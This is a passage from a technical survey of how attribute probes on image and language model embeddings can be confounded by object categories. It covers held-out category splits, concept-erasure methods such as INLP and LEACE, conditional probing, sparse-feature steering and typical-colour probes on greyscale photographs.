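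The dropped attributes were probably easy ones. On random splits, SigLIP's average selectivity was 50.1 over the full set in the study by Oneata and colleagues and 45.0 over the 211 attributes that remained. If the other changes between the studies made no difference, the dropped attributes averaged about 66 for SigLIP, and the same calculation gives 64 for CLIP and 59 for Swin-V2. A category confound would produce high scores on pure attributes, so the loss of a third was measured on the less suspect part of the dataset.

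"Tastes good" is a borderline case. If 287 of its 335 concepts are foods, as in the earlier example, a researcher could train on the foods and test on at most 48 other concepts, many of them probably drinks or foods without the food label. The few that are clearly not food or drink, such as mint toothpaste, would hardly affect the score.

### Clusters as a substitute for category labels

Fircă and colleagues recommend the clustering split. It needs no category labels, covers every concept, brings the correlation close to that of the supercategory split and keeps more of the score. The higher score is a doubtful advantage in a test, because it may mean that more of the shortcut remains. They tried between 10 and 400 clusters and chose 100 because it gave the best selectivity, a criterion that favours a lenient split. The correlation stayed at or below about 0.3 throughout that range.

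The clusters and the groups in the similarity split both come from Swin-V2's embeddings. The test concepts are therefore far from the training concepts in Swin-V2's embedding space, but another encoder may place some of them close to training concepts. This could make the test harder for Swin-V2 than for the other encoders. Swin-V2 does lose the most under clustering, 8.9 points against 5.0 to 5.7 for the others.

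But Swin-V2 also loses the most in the supercategory split, where the groups come from human labels. Its clustering loss is 49% of its supercategory loss, compared with 48% for CLIP, 44% for DINOv3 and 40% for SigLIP. If the clusters were strongly biased against Swin-V2, its percentage should be well above the others, but it is only one point above CLIP's. Building the clusters from each encoder in turn would show whether there is a bias.

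### Countries and centuries

The same problem had come up two years earlier in research on whether language models contain something like a map of the world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of places, people and events through Meta's Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to predict where each place is, when each person died or when each work appeared. For places around the world, probes on the largest model reached an $R^2$ of 0.91.

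They saw that this could happen even if the model didn't represent location at all. If the model's vectors encode only which country a place is in, a probe can learn each country's latitude from the training labels and put every place at the centre of its country. The map would then be in the probe rather than the model. The probe would be detecting country membership instead of location, just as a probe for "has four legs" can detect "is a mammal" instead.

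To test this, they trained probes with one country left out, predicted the positions of places in that country, and repeated this for the other countries. They did the same with other blocks of space and time. They measured *proximity error*, the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to the true position than the right name's is. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much of the improvement over guessing is lost when the block is held out.

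| Names | Block held out | Error, ordinary split | Error, block held out | Improvement lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 22% |
| Places in the United States | state | 0.121 | 0.188 | 18% |
| Places in New York City | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 72% |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 1% |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 4% |
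| News headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 6% |

The probes placed a country left out of training in roughly the right direction but not at the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this "weak evidence" that the model has learned features for location and that the probe memorises how to convert them into real coordinates. They add that the model might instead have a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that do not follow national borders. A feature for "Scandinavia" would help the probe place Norway even if Norway were missing from the training set, much as a detector of manufactured devices would help with office equipment.

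The probes nearly fail only on New York City, and the models may represent little of the city's geography to begin with. Garg predicted the locations from short sequences of characters in the names, without a language model, and reached an $R^2$ of 0.33. The largest Llama 2 model had reached 0.36, a difference within the margin of error. Names in the city often contain boroughs or numbers, which help less when the probe is tested on a borough it wasn't trained on.

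A second experiment is closer to the one with dogs and chairs. Gurnee and Tegmark thought a model might encode the latitude of cities along one direction and the latitude of natural landmarks along another, so they tested probes on whole types of name left out of training. For the largest model, the error on places worldwide rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so most of what the probe learned from other types carried over. The error on songs, films and books rose from 0.159 to 0.271. They attribute this larger error to a shift of the whole group, because the rank order of the predicted dates remained accurate. Measured by F1, such a shift would count as a failure of the probe.

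#### Larger blocks

Holding out a country or a century still leaves its neighbours in the training set. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) made the test harder on the same data by holding out whole continents. It also divided the historical figures into five long periods and held out each in turn. The table gives $R^2$, which is negative when the predictions are worse than always guessing the average. For GloVe, each name's vector is the average of its words' vectors.

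| Vectors | Latitude / longitude, random split | Latitude / longitude, continent held out | Year of death, random split | Year of death, period held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | −0.52 / −0.89 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.75 / 0.79 | −0.31 / −0.74 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.89 | −0.22 / −0.64 | 0.78 | 0.19 |

The Llama 2 probe predicts locations well on a random split, but when a whole continent is held out of training, its predictions there are less accurate than guessing without it. Barenholtz also shows that it is easy to score well on a random split, since someone who knew only each place's country and guessed that country's average position would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.96.

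These collapses make the models look worse than they are, because some blocks lie at the edge of the scale, where the probe has to predict values outside the range it was trained on. For Llama 2, the typical error in the year of death was between 97 and 133 years in the three middle periods, about the same as the 101 years of the random split, but it was 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest. Longitude has the same pattern. The typical error was 17 degrees for Africa and 24 for Europe, but about 150 for the Americas and Oceania, which are at opposite ends of the map.

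The distance between training and test categories also matters for attributes that have no scale, such as "has four legs". Vegetables in the training set would help a probe more on fruit than on vehicles. The average over a supercategory split mixes easy transfers, such as vegetables to fruit, with hard ones, so it needs to be broken down by held-out category.

### Truth and hallucination probes

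Some probes stay almost as accurate when tested on a category they weren't trained on. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes in 2023 to tell whether a language model was reading a true or a false statement. Garg compared their results with a classifier that saw only the characters and words of each statement. The classifier was 97–99% accurate on statements about which of two numbers is larger, so a probe's high accuracy on those statements is weak evidence that it detects truth. When Garg trained the classifier on the number statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, or chance, while probes trained and tested the same way reached 97%.

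This is stronger evidence than any yet available for attributes, because the comparison includes a shortcut shown to fail on the new category. An equivalent test for "has four legs" would train a second classifier on category labels or overall similarity and show that it fails on chairs while the probe succeeds.

The choice of split can also change which method looks better. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests ways of detecting hallucinations, or invented answers, in questions about scientists. Each scientist appears in several questions, so a random split puts questions about the same scientist in both the training and test sets. The next table compares a neural-network probe that follows an earlier method with a detector called exact perturbation. The scores are for one subset of the questions, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

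| Language model | Method | Random split | Each scientist on one side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | neural-network probe | 0.904 | 0.765 |
| Llama | exact perturbation | 0.917 | 0.908 |
| Mistral | neural-network probe | 0.867 | 0.681 |
| Mistral | exact perturbation | 0.846 | 0.824 |

On Mistral, the probe is slightly ahead under the random split but 14 points behind when tested on new scientists. The group that leaks across the split here is a single person, which is far narrower than any supercategory. Splitting by broad field of science would not have separated one scientist's questions from another's any more reliably than splitting by person does.

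## Removing category information from the representation

A researcher can also change the embeddings instead of the examples, by removing the information that lets a linear probe detect food. A linear probe for "tastes good" then has to use something else. This approach doesn't require choosing matched negatives in advance, but it still depends on exceptions such as raw flour, which is a food that doesn't taste good. Removing information about food also usually removes some information about taste.

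### Subtracting category means

The simplest method takes the embeddings and a category label for each concept. A concept with embedding $x$ in category $c$ gets the new embedding

$$x' = x - \mu_c$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average embedding of the category's training concepts. Every category then has the same average, zero. The researcher refits the probe on the new embeddings and subtracts the same averages from the test concepts. If concepts belong to several categories, as in THINGSplus, the researcher can instead predict the embeddings from the category labels by linear regression and keep the part that the regression fails to predict.

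In the two-coordinate embeddings used earlier, the first coordinate is 3 for foods and −3 for non-foods, and the second is 1 for concepts that taste good and −1 for those that don't. There are four foods, three of which taste good, and four non-foods, one of which does. A difference-of-means probe on these embeddings has weights (3, 2). The average embedding is (3, 0.5) for foods and (−3, −0.5) for non-foods. Subtracting each concept's category average from its embedding and refitting the probe gives weights (0, 1.5).

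| Concepts | Taste good? | Original embedding | Score | New embedding | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three good-tasting foods | yes | (3, 1) | 11 | (0, 0.5) | 0.75 |
| Raw flour | no | (3, −1) | 7 | (0, −1.5) | −2.25 |
| Mint toothpaste | yes | (−3, 1) | −7 | (0, 1.5) | 2.25 |
| Three pieces of furniture | no | (−3, −1) | −11 | (0, −0.5) | −0.75 |

The original probe gets flour and toothpaste wrong, and the refitted probe gets all eight concepts right. But the subtraction also changed the taste coordinate. Good-tasting foods went from 1 to 0.5 and toothpaste went from 1 to 1.5, because the average that the researcher subtracted from the foods included their average taste.

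Any change to an embedding can lower a probe's score, so the method needs a control. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) describes one for parts of speech. The researchers subtract the average verb vector from noun vectors, run the probe again, and compare the result with that of subtracting random vectors.

### The overlap requirement

Suppose all four foods taste good and none of the non-foods do. The category averages are then (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and subtracting them leaves all eight concepts at (0, 0). Real foods would still differ after the subtraction, but they would all have the same label, so none of their remaining differences could be related to taste. The method works only if there is *overlap*, meaning that at least one category contains concepts both with and without the attribute.

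*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee et al., 2025) notes that no method can separate two properties that are completely correlated in the data unless it makes further assumptions. In theory, a few exceptions to the correlation are enough to separate them, but a reliable estimate may need more.

Removing category information can leave little variance in the labels for a probe to fit. In the earlier illustration, 287 of 295 foods and 48 of the other 1,559 concepts taste good. About 80% of the variance in these taste labels lies between foods and non-foods, and a linear fit to the new embeddings cannot account for any of it. Only about a seventh of the remaining 20% comes from differences among foods, so the refitted probe would learn mostly from the 48 good-tasting concepts outside the food category.

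### Iterative nullspace projection

Subtracting averages requires a category label for every new concept. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a method that needs labels only for training, called *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). It starts by training a linear classifier to detect the category. If the classifier's weight vector $w$ has a length of 1, the method replaces each embedding with

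$$x' = x - (w \cdot x)\,w$$

The projection deletes the only direction the classifier used, so the classifier now gives every concept the same score. A new classifier may still detect the category from other directions, so the researcher trains one, deletes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier predicts the category better than guessing. The result is a single projection matrix that can be applied to any embedding.

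Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe vectors for words that lean male or female. A linear classifier told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network trained on the same projected vectors still reached 85.0%, so the vectors still contained gender information that linear classifiers could not detect.

INLP can delete much more than the category. With 53 supercategories, each round can remove up to 53 directions, so six rounds could remove all 300 dimensions of a GloVe vector. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues also applies in reverse, so a category classifier can use directions that encode something else. If a classifier trained to detect food puts weight on taste, INLP deletes that direction too.

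One projection can be enough to hide a category from linear classifiers. To hide gender, Haghighatkhah and colleagues (2022) deleted only the direction between the average vectors of the two groups (*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*). This worked about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. The number of rounds also does not measure how many dimensions a category occupies, because it depends on the coordinates used for the embeddings (*Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates*, 2026).

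### Least-squares concept erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can predict the category better than a constant guess if and only if every category has the same average embedding. They call this condition *linear guardedness*. Subtracting each category's average achieves it, as does deleting the direction between the two averages when there are only two categories.

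Their own method, *least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE), achieves it with the smallest possible change to the embeddings, measured by the mean squared distance. ("Concept" here means any property that a researcher wants to erase.) It takes embeddings and category labels and computes a formula to apply to every embedding:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average embedding. The matrix $W$ *whitens* the embeddings, rescaling the space so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. $P$ picks out the part of the whitened embedding that varies with the category labels, and $W^{+}$ converts that part back to the original scale. The formula then subtracts the result from $x$.

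If each item belongs to exactly one of k categories, LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's embeddings, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, but a classifier could still detect the tags better than the baseline.

The guarantee covers linear classifiers on the data used to compute the formula. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) also tested classifiers outside that guarantee. They used LEACE to erase one facial attribute at a time from the embeddings of four image encoders, for 85 pairs of attributes in the CelebA face photographs. The scores are again shares of correctly ordered pairs. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for erasure, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear classifiers averaged 0.54 to 0.55 and neural networks averaged 0.86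 to 0.90.

For linear attribute probes, how well the erasure carries over to new concepts matters more than what neural networks can detect. He et al. show that the error on new data grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs, whereas a probe on McRae×THINGS trains on about 1,483 concepts with embeddings of up to 2,048 dimensions. A researcher should therefore check whether a new probe can still detect food in the test concepts after the erasure.

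### Attribute information lost with the category

A taste probe may score lower after a researcher erases the food category from the representation because the probe was detecting food, or because the erasure also damaged information about taste. The researcher can't tell which from the drop alone.

In the eight-concept example, the difference between the average food and the average non-food is (6, 1), not (6, 0), because the foods taste better on average. Deleting that direction therefore removes some taste information along with the category. Apart from a change of scale, the remaining coordinate puts the good-tasting foods at 0.5, flour at −1.5, toothpaste at 1.5 and furniture at −0.5, the same values as after subtracting the category means. Good-tasting foods and bad-tasting furniture were 2 apart in taste and are now only 1 apart.

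He and colleagues give a formula for this loss. Let $\beta$ be the share of foods that taste good minus the share of non-foods that do. If taste is equally clear in both groups, the gap between good-tasting foods and bad-tasting non-foods shrinks to $1 - \beta$ times its former size. In the example, $\beta$ is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the gap halves. In the illustration with 295 foods, $\beta$ is 0.94, so only 6% of the gap remains. Most comparisons between a good-tasting and a bad-tasting concept pair a good-tasting food with a bad-tasting non-food, so the score would fall sharply even if the original embedding encoded taste perfectly.

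They also prove that no linear method can avoid the conflict. A perfect taste detector that outputs 1 for good-tasting things and 0 for the rest averages 0.97 on foods and 0.03 on non-foods. Linear guardedness requires every linear score to have the same average in both groups, which rules out this detector.

Medical images provide a real example. He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays. The property to detect was a collapsed lung, and the confound to erase was the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. The lung was collapsed in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The embeddings came from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. The table gives the share of pairs that probes for a collapsed lung ordered correctly.

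| Probe and images | Original | After LEACE | After erasing tubes within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all images | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Linear probe, images without tubes | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Neural-network probe, all images | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The linear probe's score fell from 0.907 to 0.731, but the neural network's fell by only 0.021, so most of the information about the lung was still in the embeddings, in a form that a linear probe could no longer use. The linear probe had relied on tubes to some extent, since it originally recognised a collapsed lung more easily when a tube was present. But its score also fell on images without tubes, where detecting a tube could not have helped, so the drop alone does not show that it had mostly detected tubes.

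#### Erasing the category separately for each label

The last column of the table comes from a variant of LEACE that avoids most of this damage. It compares images with and without tubes only among patients with the same diagnosis, then deletes the directions in which they differ. For taste, a researcher would compare good-tasting foods with good-tasting non-foods, and bad-tasting foods with bad-tasting non-foods. In the eight-concept example, both differences are (6, 0). Deleting that direction removes the category and leaves the taste coordinate at 1 and −1. Ravfogel and colleagues had already used a similar refinement of INLP, training each round's classifier on people from a single profession.

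The variant needs examples of all four combinations of category and attribute. He et al. set a minimum of 50 per combination, so a dataset with eight bad-tasting foods would have far too few. Even the roughly 100 training images with a tube but no collapsed lung gave only an approximate estimate in 768 dimensions. On the CelebA pairs, most of which are only weakly correlated, the variant's advantage over LEACE was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

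In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduced SPLICE, which can erase the category while preserving the covariance between the embeddings and the attribute. They also proved that a probe refitted without regularisation makes the same predictions after SPLICE as after LEACE, because its predictions depend only on which directions were deleted, and both methods delete the same ones. SPLICE can still help if a researcher uses regularisation or leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

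The angle between the food and taste directions also limits how well any linear map can separate them. If their cosine similarity is $\rho$, deleting the food direction with an orthogonal projection leaves $1 - \rho^2$ of the taste direction's squared length, or 19% if $\rho$ is 0.9. An oblique projection can delete food and keep taste whole, but *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) proves that it must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$, about 2.3 for the same $\rho$. This also amplifies any noise in those vectors. If $\rho$ is 1, no linear map can delete food and keep taste.

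A researcher can estimate the side effects of erasure by probing for other attributes before and after it. *MANCE* (2026) does this on CelebA with the five attributes most correlated with the erased one and the five least correlated. If only the first five become harder to detect, the method has removed correlated attributes along with the erased one. After erasing the food category, a researcher could compare probes for "tastes sweet" and "is red" in the same way.

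### Conditional probing

*Conditional probing* leaves the embedding intact and gives the probe the category labels as extra inputs. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train two probes and subtract their scores:

$$\text{gain} = \text{Perf}([B; x]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

Here $B$ is the known information, such as 53 numbers that record a concept's supercategories, and $x$ is the embedding. The first probe receives both, and the second receives $B$ with zeros in place of the embedding. The difference is what the embedding adds once the category is known.

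Conditional probing measures how much the embedding improves predictions already based on categories. Suppose that categories alone predict taste with an F1 of 0.91, the embedding alone with 0.90, and the two together with 0.95. Conditional probing gives a gain of 0.04, because the embedding helps with concepts whose taste is predicted wrongly from categories alone. Subtracting the category classifier's score from an ordinary probe's score instead gives −0.01, which suggests that the embedding contributes nothing.

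Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to part-of-speech tags in ELMo, with the fixed vector for each word as $B$. They measured each layer's gain as the reduction, in bits, in a probe's uncertainty about the tag. Under ordinary subtraction, the gain was 0.20 bits for ELMo's first layer and 0.16 for its second. Conditional probing narrowed the gap, with gains of 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent weakness came from having lost information that the fixed word vector already supplied.

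Overlap between the category and the attribute limits this method too. In the example with 295 foods, the taste labels contain about 0.68 bits of uncertainty per concept. Knowing whether a concept is a food removes 0.49 bits, so even a perfect embedding could add only 0.20. If the food and taste labels matched exactly, no embedding could add anything, even one that encoded taste perfectly.

A positive gain can still come from a narrower group, such as berries, or from foods without a food label. A gain near zero can come from overfitting, since the first probe may have 1,024 extra inputs.

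Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of prediction by using an *encoding probe*, which predicts a model's internal vectors from a list of known features. They then leave out one feature and measure how much more of the vectors' variance goes unexplained. For taste, a researcher would predict the embeddings from the category and taste labels together, then from the category labels alone. In BERT and several speech models, leaving out grammatical features made the prediction worse even when word vectors remained among the predictors, so those models encode something about grammar beyond the identity of the words.

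Shen and colleagues also measure how much of an embedding's variance a property explains. In a speech model trained to identify speakers, a decoding probe could still detect speech sounds in the top layers, but the sounds explained almost none of the variance there. They stress that their method finds statistical associations and cannot show what the model uses.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

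In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested a method on a confound they had built into the training data. They trained a linear classifier on the internal vectors of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training biographies were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

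Their method, SHIFT, relies on *sparse autoencoders*, which are networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Each direction is called a feature, and people can often tell what it responds to. The researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy and found 67 that mattered. They read examples of text that activated each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, including features that promote words associated with women. They set those 55 to zero, then retrained the classifier on the original biographies.

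| Classifier | Accuracy on profession (%) | Agreement with gender (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier mostly detected gender. After SHIFT, it was about as accurate on profession as a classifier trained on balanced data, even though the training labels contained no overlap. The people who judged the features supplied the information that separated gender from profession.

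The same approach could work for food and taste if a model had separate features for them and people could tell which was which. Telling them apart may be harder than it is for gender, because a feature that responds to descriptions of delicious desserts could be a food feature or a taste feature.

### Changing one property and measuring the others

SHIFT succeeded on one pair of properties in one small model. Mueller and colleagues asked more generally whether features and probes that seem to detect a single property also affect only that property. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as science or news). They controlled the correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, by repeating some sentences more often. They tested Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma 2 2B.

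Linear probes recovered the properties better than sparse features did at correlations up to 0.9, but their performance began to fall once the correlation passed 0.5. Most sparse features responded to only one property, but each property was spread over several features, and a classifier usually needed about ten of them to reach its best performance.

The researchers then intervened in the model, a technique called *steering*. For each value, such as "past tense", they took the sparse feature most strongly correlated with it and set that feature to five times its highest normal activation. They used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much this changed every property. *Selectivity* is the feature's effect on the intended value divided by its total effect on the values of other properties. *Independence* is the effect of a value's own feature on that value divided by the total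 effect on it from the features for other properties. The table gives the averages for three types of sparse autoencoder.

| Sparse autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
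| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Steering changed the intended property as expected, but it also changed many others. The average scores are all below 1, so the side effects together were typically larger than the intended effect. Each side-effect total adds up the effects on several values, so a single side effect was usually smaller than the intended one. Some features were much more selective than average, with scores up to 1.29.

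The side effects were about as common even when the properties were almost uncorrelated in the training data, so correlated data alone cannot explain them. Interactions between features cannot explain them either, because each feature affected several properties by itself, and steering two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

Mueller and colleagues showed that steering a sparse feature that responds to one property can also change others. They didn't steer directions found by linear probes, so their results don't show how selective a taste probe's direction would be.

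### What intervention adds to decoding

A probe's score shows that a researcher can predict an attribute from an embedding, but not that the model uses the information. For example, linear probes detect parts of speech best in BERT's earlier layers, but Belrose and colleagues found that erasing this information from one layer at a time harmed the model's predictions most at layer 11 of 12.

The size of such an effect depends on how much else the intervention changes. Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information from every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B, using LEACE and an older method that both hid it from linear classifiers. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with the older method, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. They attribute the difference between the methods to collateral damage and point out that using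 only the older method would have exaggerated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

To test a taste probe, a researcher could add its weight vector to a language model's internal vector for "toothpaste" and see which words become more likely. If "delicious" became more likely but "recipe" and "ingredient" did not, the probe's vector would affect taste without making toothpaste more like a food. If all three became more likely, the probe's vector would still be mixed with the food category, even if the probe had scored well.

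## Attributes inferred from what an object is

Matched negatives, held-out categories and erasure all treat the category as a confound. Yet people often infer an object's attributes from its category. For example, someone who has never eaten a greengage can guess that it is sweet after hearing that it is a fruit. If a probe also predicts sweetness from "fruit", whether that counts as knowledge depends largely on whether the link between fruit and sweetness is stored in the model or only in the labels the researcher used to train the probe.

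### Confound or knowledge

Suppose an embedding separates fruits from everything else but contains no other information about taste. A researcher labels most of the fruits as sweet and trains a probe, which does well on unseen fruits. The probe would do just as well if the researcher had given the same fruits a meaningless label, such as "daxable". In both cases, the embedding only identifies the fruits, and the probe learns from the labels to associate fruits with the attribute. On this view, it is false to claim that the model encodes sweetness. Similarly, a probe can draw a map of the world from embeddings that encode only countries.

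The opposing argument starts from the fact that categories carry information about attributes. In the theory of Saxe and colleagues, a network learns a category because its members share attributes, so the category partly summarises those attributes. People also use categories this way when they reason. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) recounts a finding from earlier psychology that people who hear that robins have sesamoid bones expect sparrows to have them too, but are much less sure about whales.

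Some attributes also belong to a kind of object rather than to any single example of it. Bananas are typically yellow, even if a particular banana is unripe or photographed in black and white. A model shown the black-and-white photograph can hardly infer the typical colour without recognising a banana, or at least something like one. Erasing all information about the object's identity would therefore erase the only evidence of its typical colour.

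The second argument is strong for a model that contains the link from fruit to sweetness. It does not apply to an embedding that contains only "fruit", because the probe then learned the link from the researcher's labels.

### Three claims about an attribute

The statement that a model "encodes" an attribute can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
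| The attribute can be predicted from the embedding | A probe beats guessing on unseen concepts, after the researcher has removed direct cues from the input |
| The embedding represents the attribute separately from the category | The probe separates members of the same category and works on categories absent from training, or the attribute labels explain variation in the embeddings that category labels do not |
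| The model uses the attribute | Changing the relevant part of the model's internal vector changes its answers about the attribute, while its answers about the category stay the same |

An embedding that contains only "fruit" is enough to make the first claim true, but not the second. Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that their mapping recovers similarity and not properties. This disputes the second claim, but the first can still be true.

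The second and third claims are independent. An embedding may represent sweetness separately even if the rest of the model doesn't use it. Conversely, a language model may answer correctly that plums are sweet because its early layers identify plums as fruit and its later layers infer "sweet" from "fruit". Such a model has some information about sweetness, but a probe on its early layers would detect only fruit.

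If an attribute and a category apply to exactly the same concepts, a researcher needs artificial inputs that separate the two, or an intervention in the model, to show that a probe detects the attribute rather than the category.

### Typical colour in greyscale photographs

Colour is convenient to study because a researcher can remove it from a photograph and leave the object recognisable. Chen and colleagues collected up to five photographs each of 708 kinds of object, and took each object's typical colour from Wikidata, a public database. They used ten colours and kept only entries with a single colour. Pokémon characters dominated the Wikidata entries, so they limited the characters to 50.

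They converted every photograph to greyscale and equalised its brightness levels, because brightness alone might otherwise reveal that a pale object was white or yellow. They trained probes on each layer of five image encoders and tested the probes on objects absent from training. The table shows accuracy at each encoder's best layer. The figures for colour photographs are calculated from the other two columns.

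| Encoder | Colour photographs (%) | Greyscale, equalised (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 76.6 | 43.8 | 32.8 |
| SigLIP | 81.9 | 42.4 | 39.5 |
| CLIP | 76.4 | 41.5 | 34.9 |
| ViT-MAE | 75.6 | 40.3 | 35.3 |
| Swin-V2 | 77.3 | 40.2 | 37.1 |

Colour probes on ordinary photographs rely heavily on visible colour, but their accuracy is still about 40% without it, compared with 14% for always choosing white, the most common colour. In the DINOv2 family, accuracy on the greyscale photographs rose with encoder size, from 41.8% for the smallest to 48.0% for the largest.

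Greyscale conversion could leave traces of the original colour. To check, Chen and colleagues used an existing set of photographs in which each object appears in its typical colour and in a false one, such as a blue strawberry. They converted both versions to greyscale. A probe for the false colour did little better than always guessing the most common one. Probes for the typical colour did much better, and about equally well on the two versions. The remaining signal therefore depends on the object rather than the original colour of the pixels.

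#### Agreement with the predicted object

Chen and colleagues treat identity as part of what they are studying, not as a confound. To see how closely colour follows identity, they trained a second probe to name the object in each greyscale photograph, then counted how often the colour probe chose the typical colour of the named object, even if the name was wrong. The two probes agreed on about 55–65% of the test objects for CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and Swin-V2, and on fewer for ViT-MAE. Unrelated probes that each followed the dataset's mix of colours would agree about 10% of the time.

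The agreement (55–65%) is higher than the colour probes' accuracy (at most 44%). When the object probe is right, the two probes agree only if the colour is also right, so at least 11 percentage points of the agreement must come from objects that the object probe misidentified. For example, the object probe might mistake a grey lime for a lemon while the colour probe, which had no limes in its training data, outputs "yellow". This counts as agreement although limes are green. Two probes that both responded to the lime's resemblance to a lemon would behave this way.

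The result shows that the colour probe depends on what the object looks like, but not that the encoder represents yellow. A probe could reach 40% by learning that things resembling leafy vegetables are green and things resembling polar animals are white. Broad categories predict colour less well than they predict taste, since fruits come in many colours, but narrow groups such as citrus fruits or red berries could predict it much better. Chen and colleagues do not report how well category labels alone predict colour, or how well the probes perform within one category or on categories absent from training. Their data support the first of the three claims but do not settle the second.

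One of their other results suggests that the colour probe does not need the object's exact identity. They tested CLIP's image encoder before and after other developers trained it further as part of mPLUG-Owl, a model that connects an image encoder to a language model. The further training reduced the accuracy of linear object probes on greyscale photographs from 64.4% to 7.0%, but that of colour probes only from 43.0% to 30.8%. However, naming one of 708 objects is much harder than recognising a vegetable, and the broader category may well have survived the further training too.

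#### Training on colour without objects

In a stricter test, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, scanned the brains of three macaques while the animals looked at greyscale photographs of six foods from their diet: strawberries, watermelon, cabbage, kiwi, bananas and corn. The researchers trained a classifier on the brain responses to three of the foods, one red, one green and one yellow, and tested it on the other three. But bananas and corn are both long as well as yellow, so the classifier could have detected shape. When they left out those two foods, the classifier could still tell red foods from green ones in three of the seven colour-sensitive areas.

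They then trained a classifier on responses to plain red, green and yellow stripes and tested it on responses to the greyscale foods. In six of the seven areas, it identified the food's typical colour more often than the one-in-three rate expected from guessing. The training data contained no foods, so the link between each food and its colour must have come from the monkeys' brains, not from the classifier's training.

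A researcher could test an image encoder in the same way, by training a colour probe on plain coloured patches and applying it to greyscale bananas. If the probe detected yellow, that would be good evidence that the encoder fills in the missing colour. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the encoder might represent visible and typical colour along different directions. The approach doesn't extend easily to taste, because a photograph can show sweetness only by showing something sweet.

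### Inheriting an invented property

Researchers can test where the link is stored in a different way by asking language models about a meaningless property. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2025) uses questions of the form "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The models cannot have learned which things are daxable, so they can answer only from the relationship between birds and robins. The test uses no probe labels.

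The researchers took 2,016 pairs of a category and one of its members from THINGS, and added the same number of pairs in which the object was not a member. Half of the non-members were the objects most similar to the category and half were the least similar. A model that relies on a stored taxonomy should extend the property to every member and to nothing else, while one that relies on similarity should also extend it to non-members that resemble the category.

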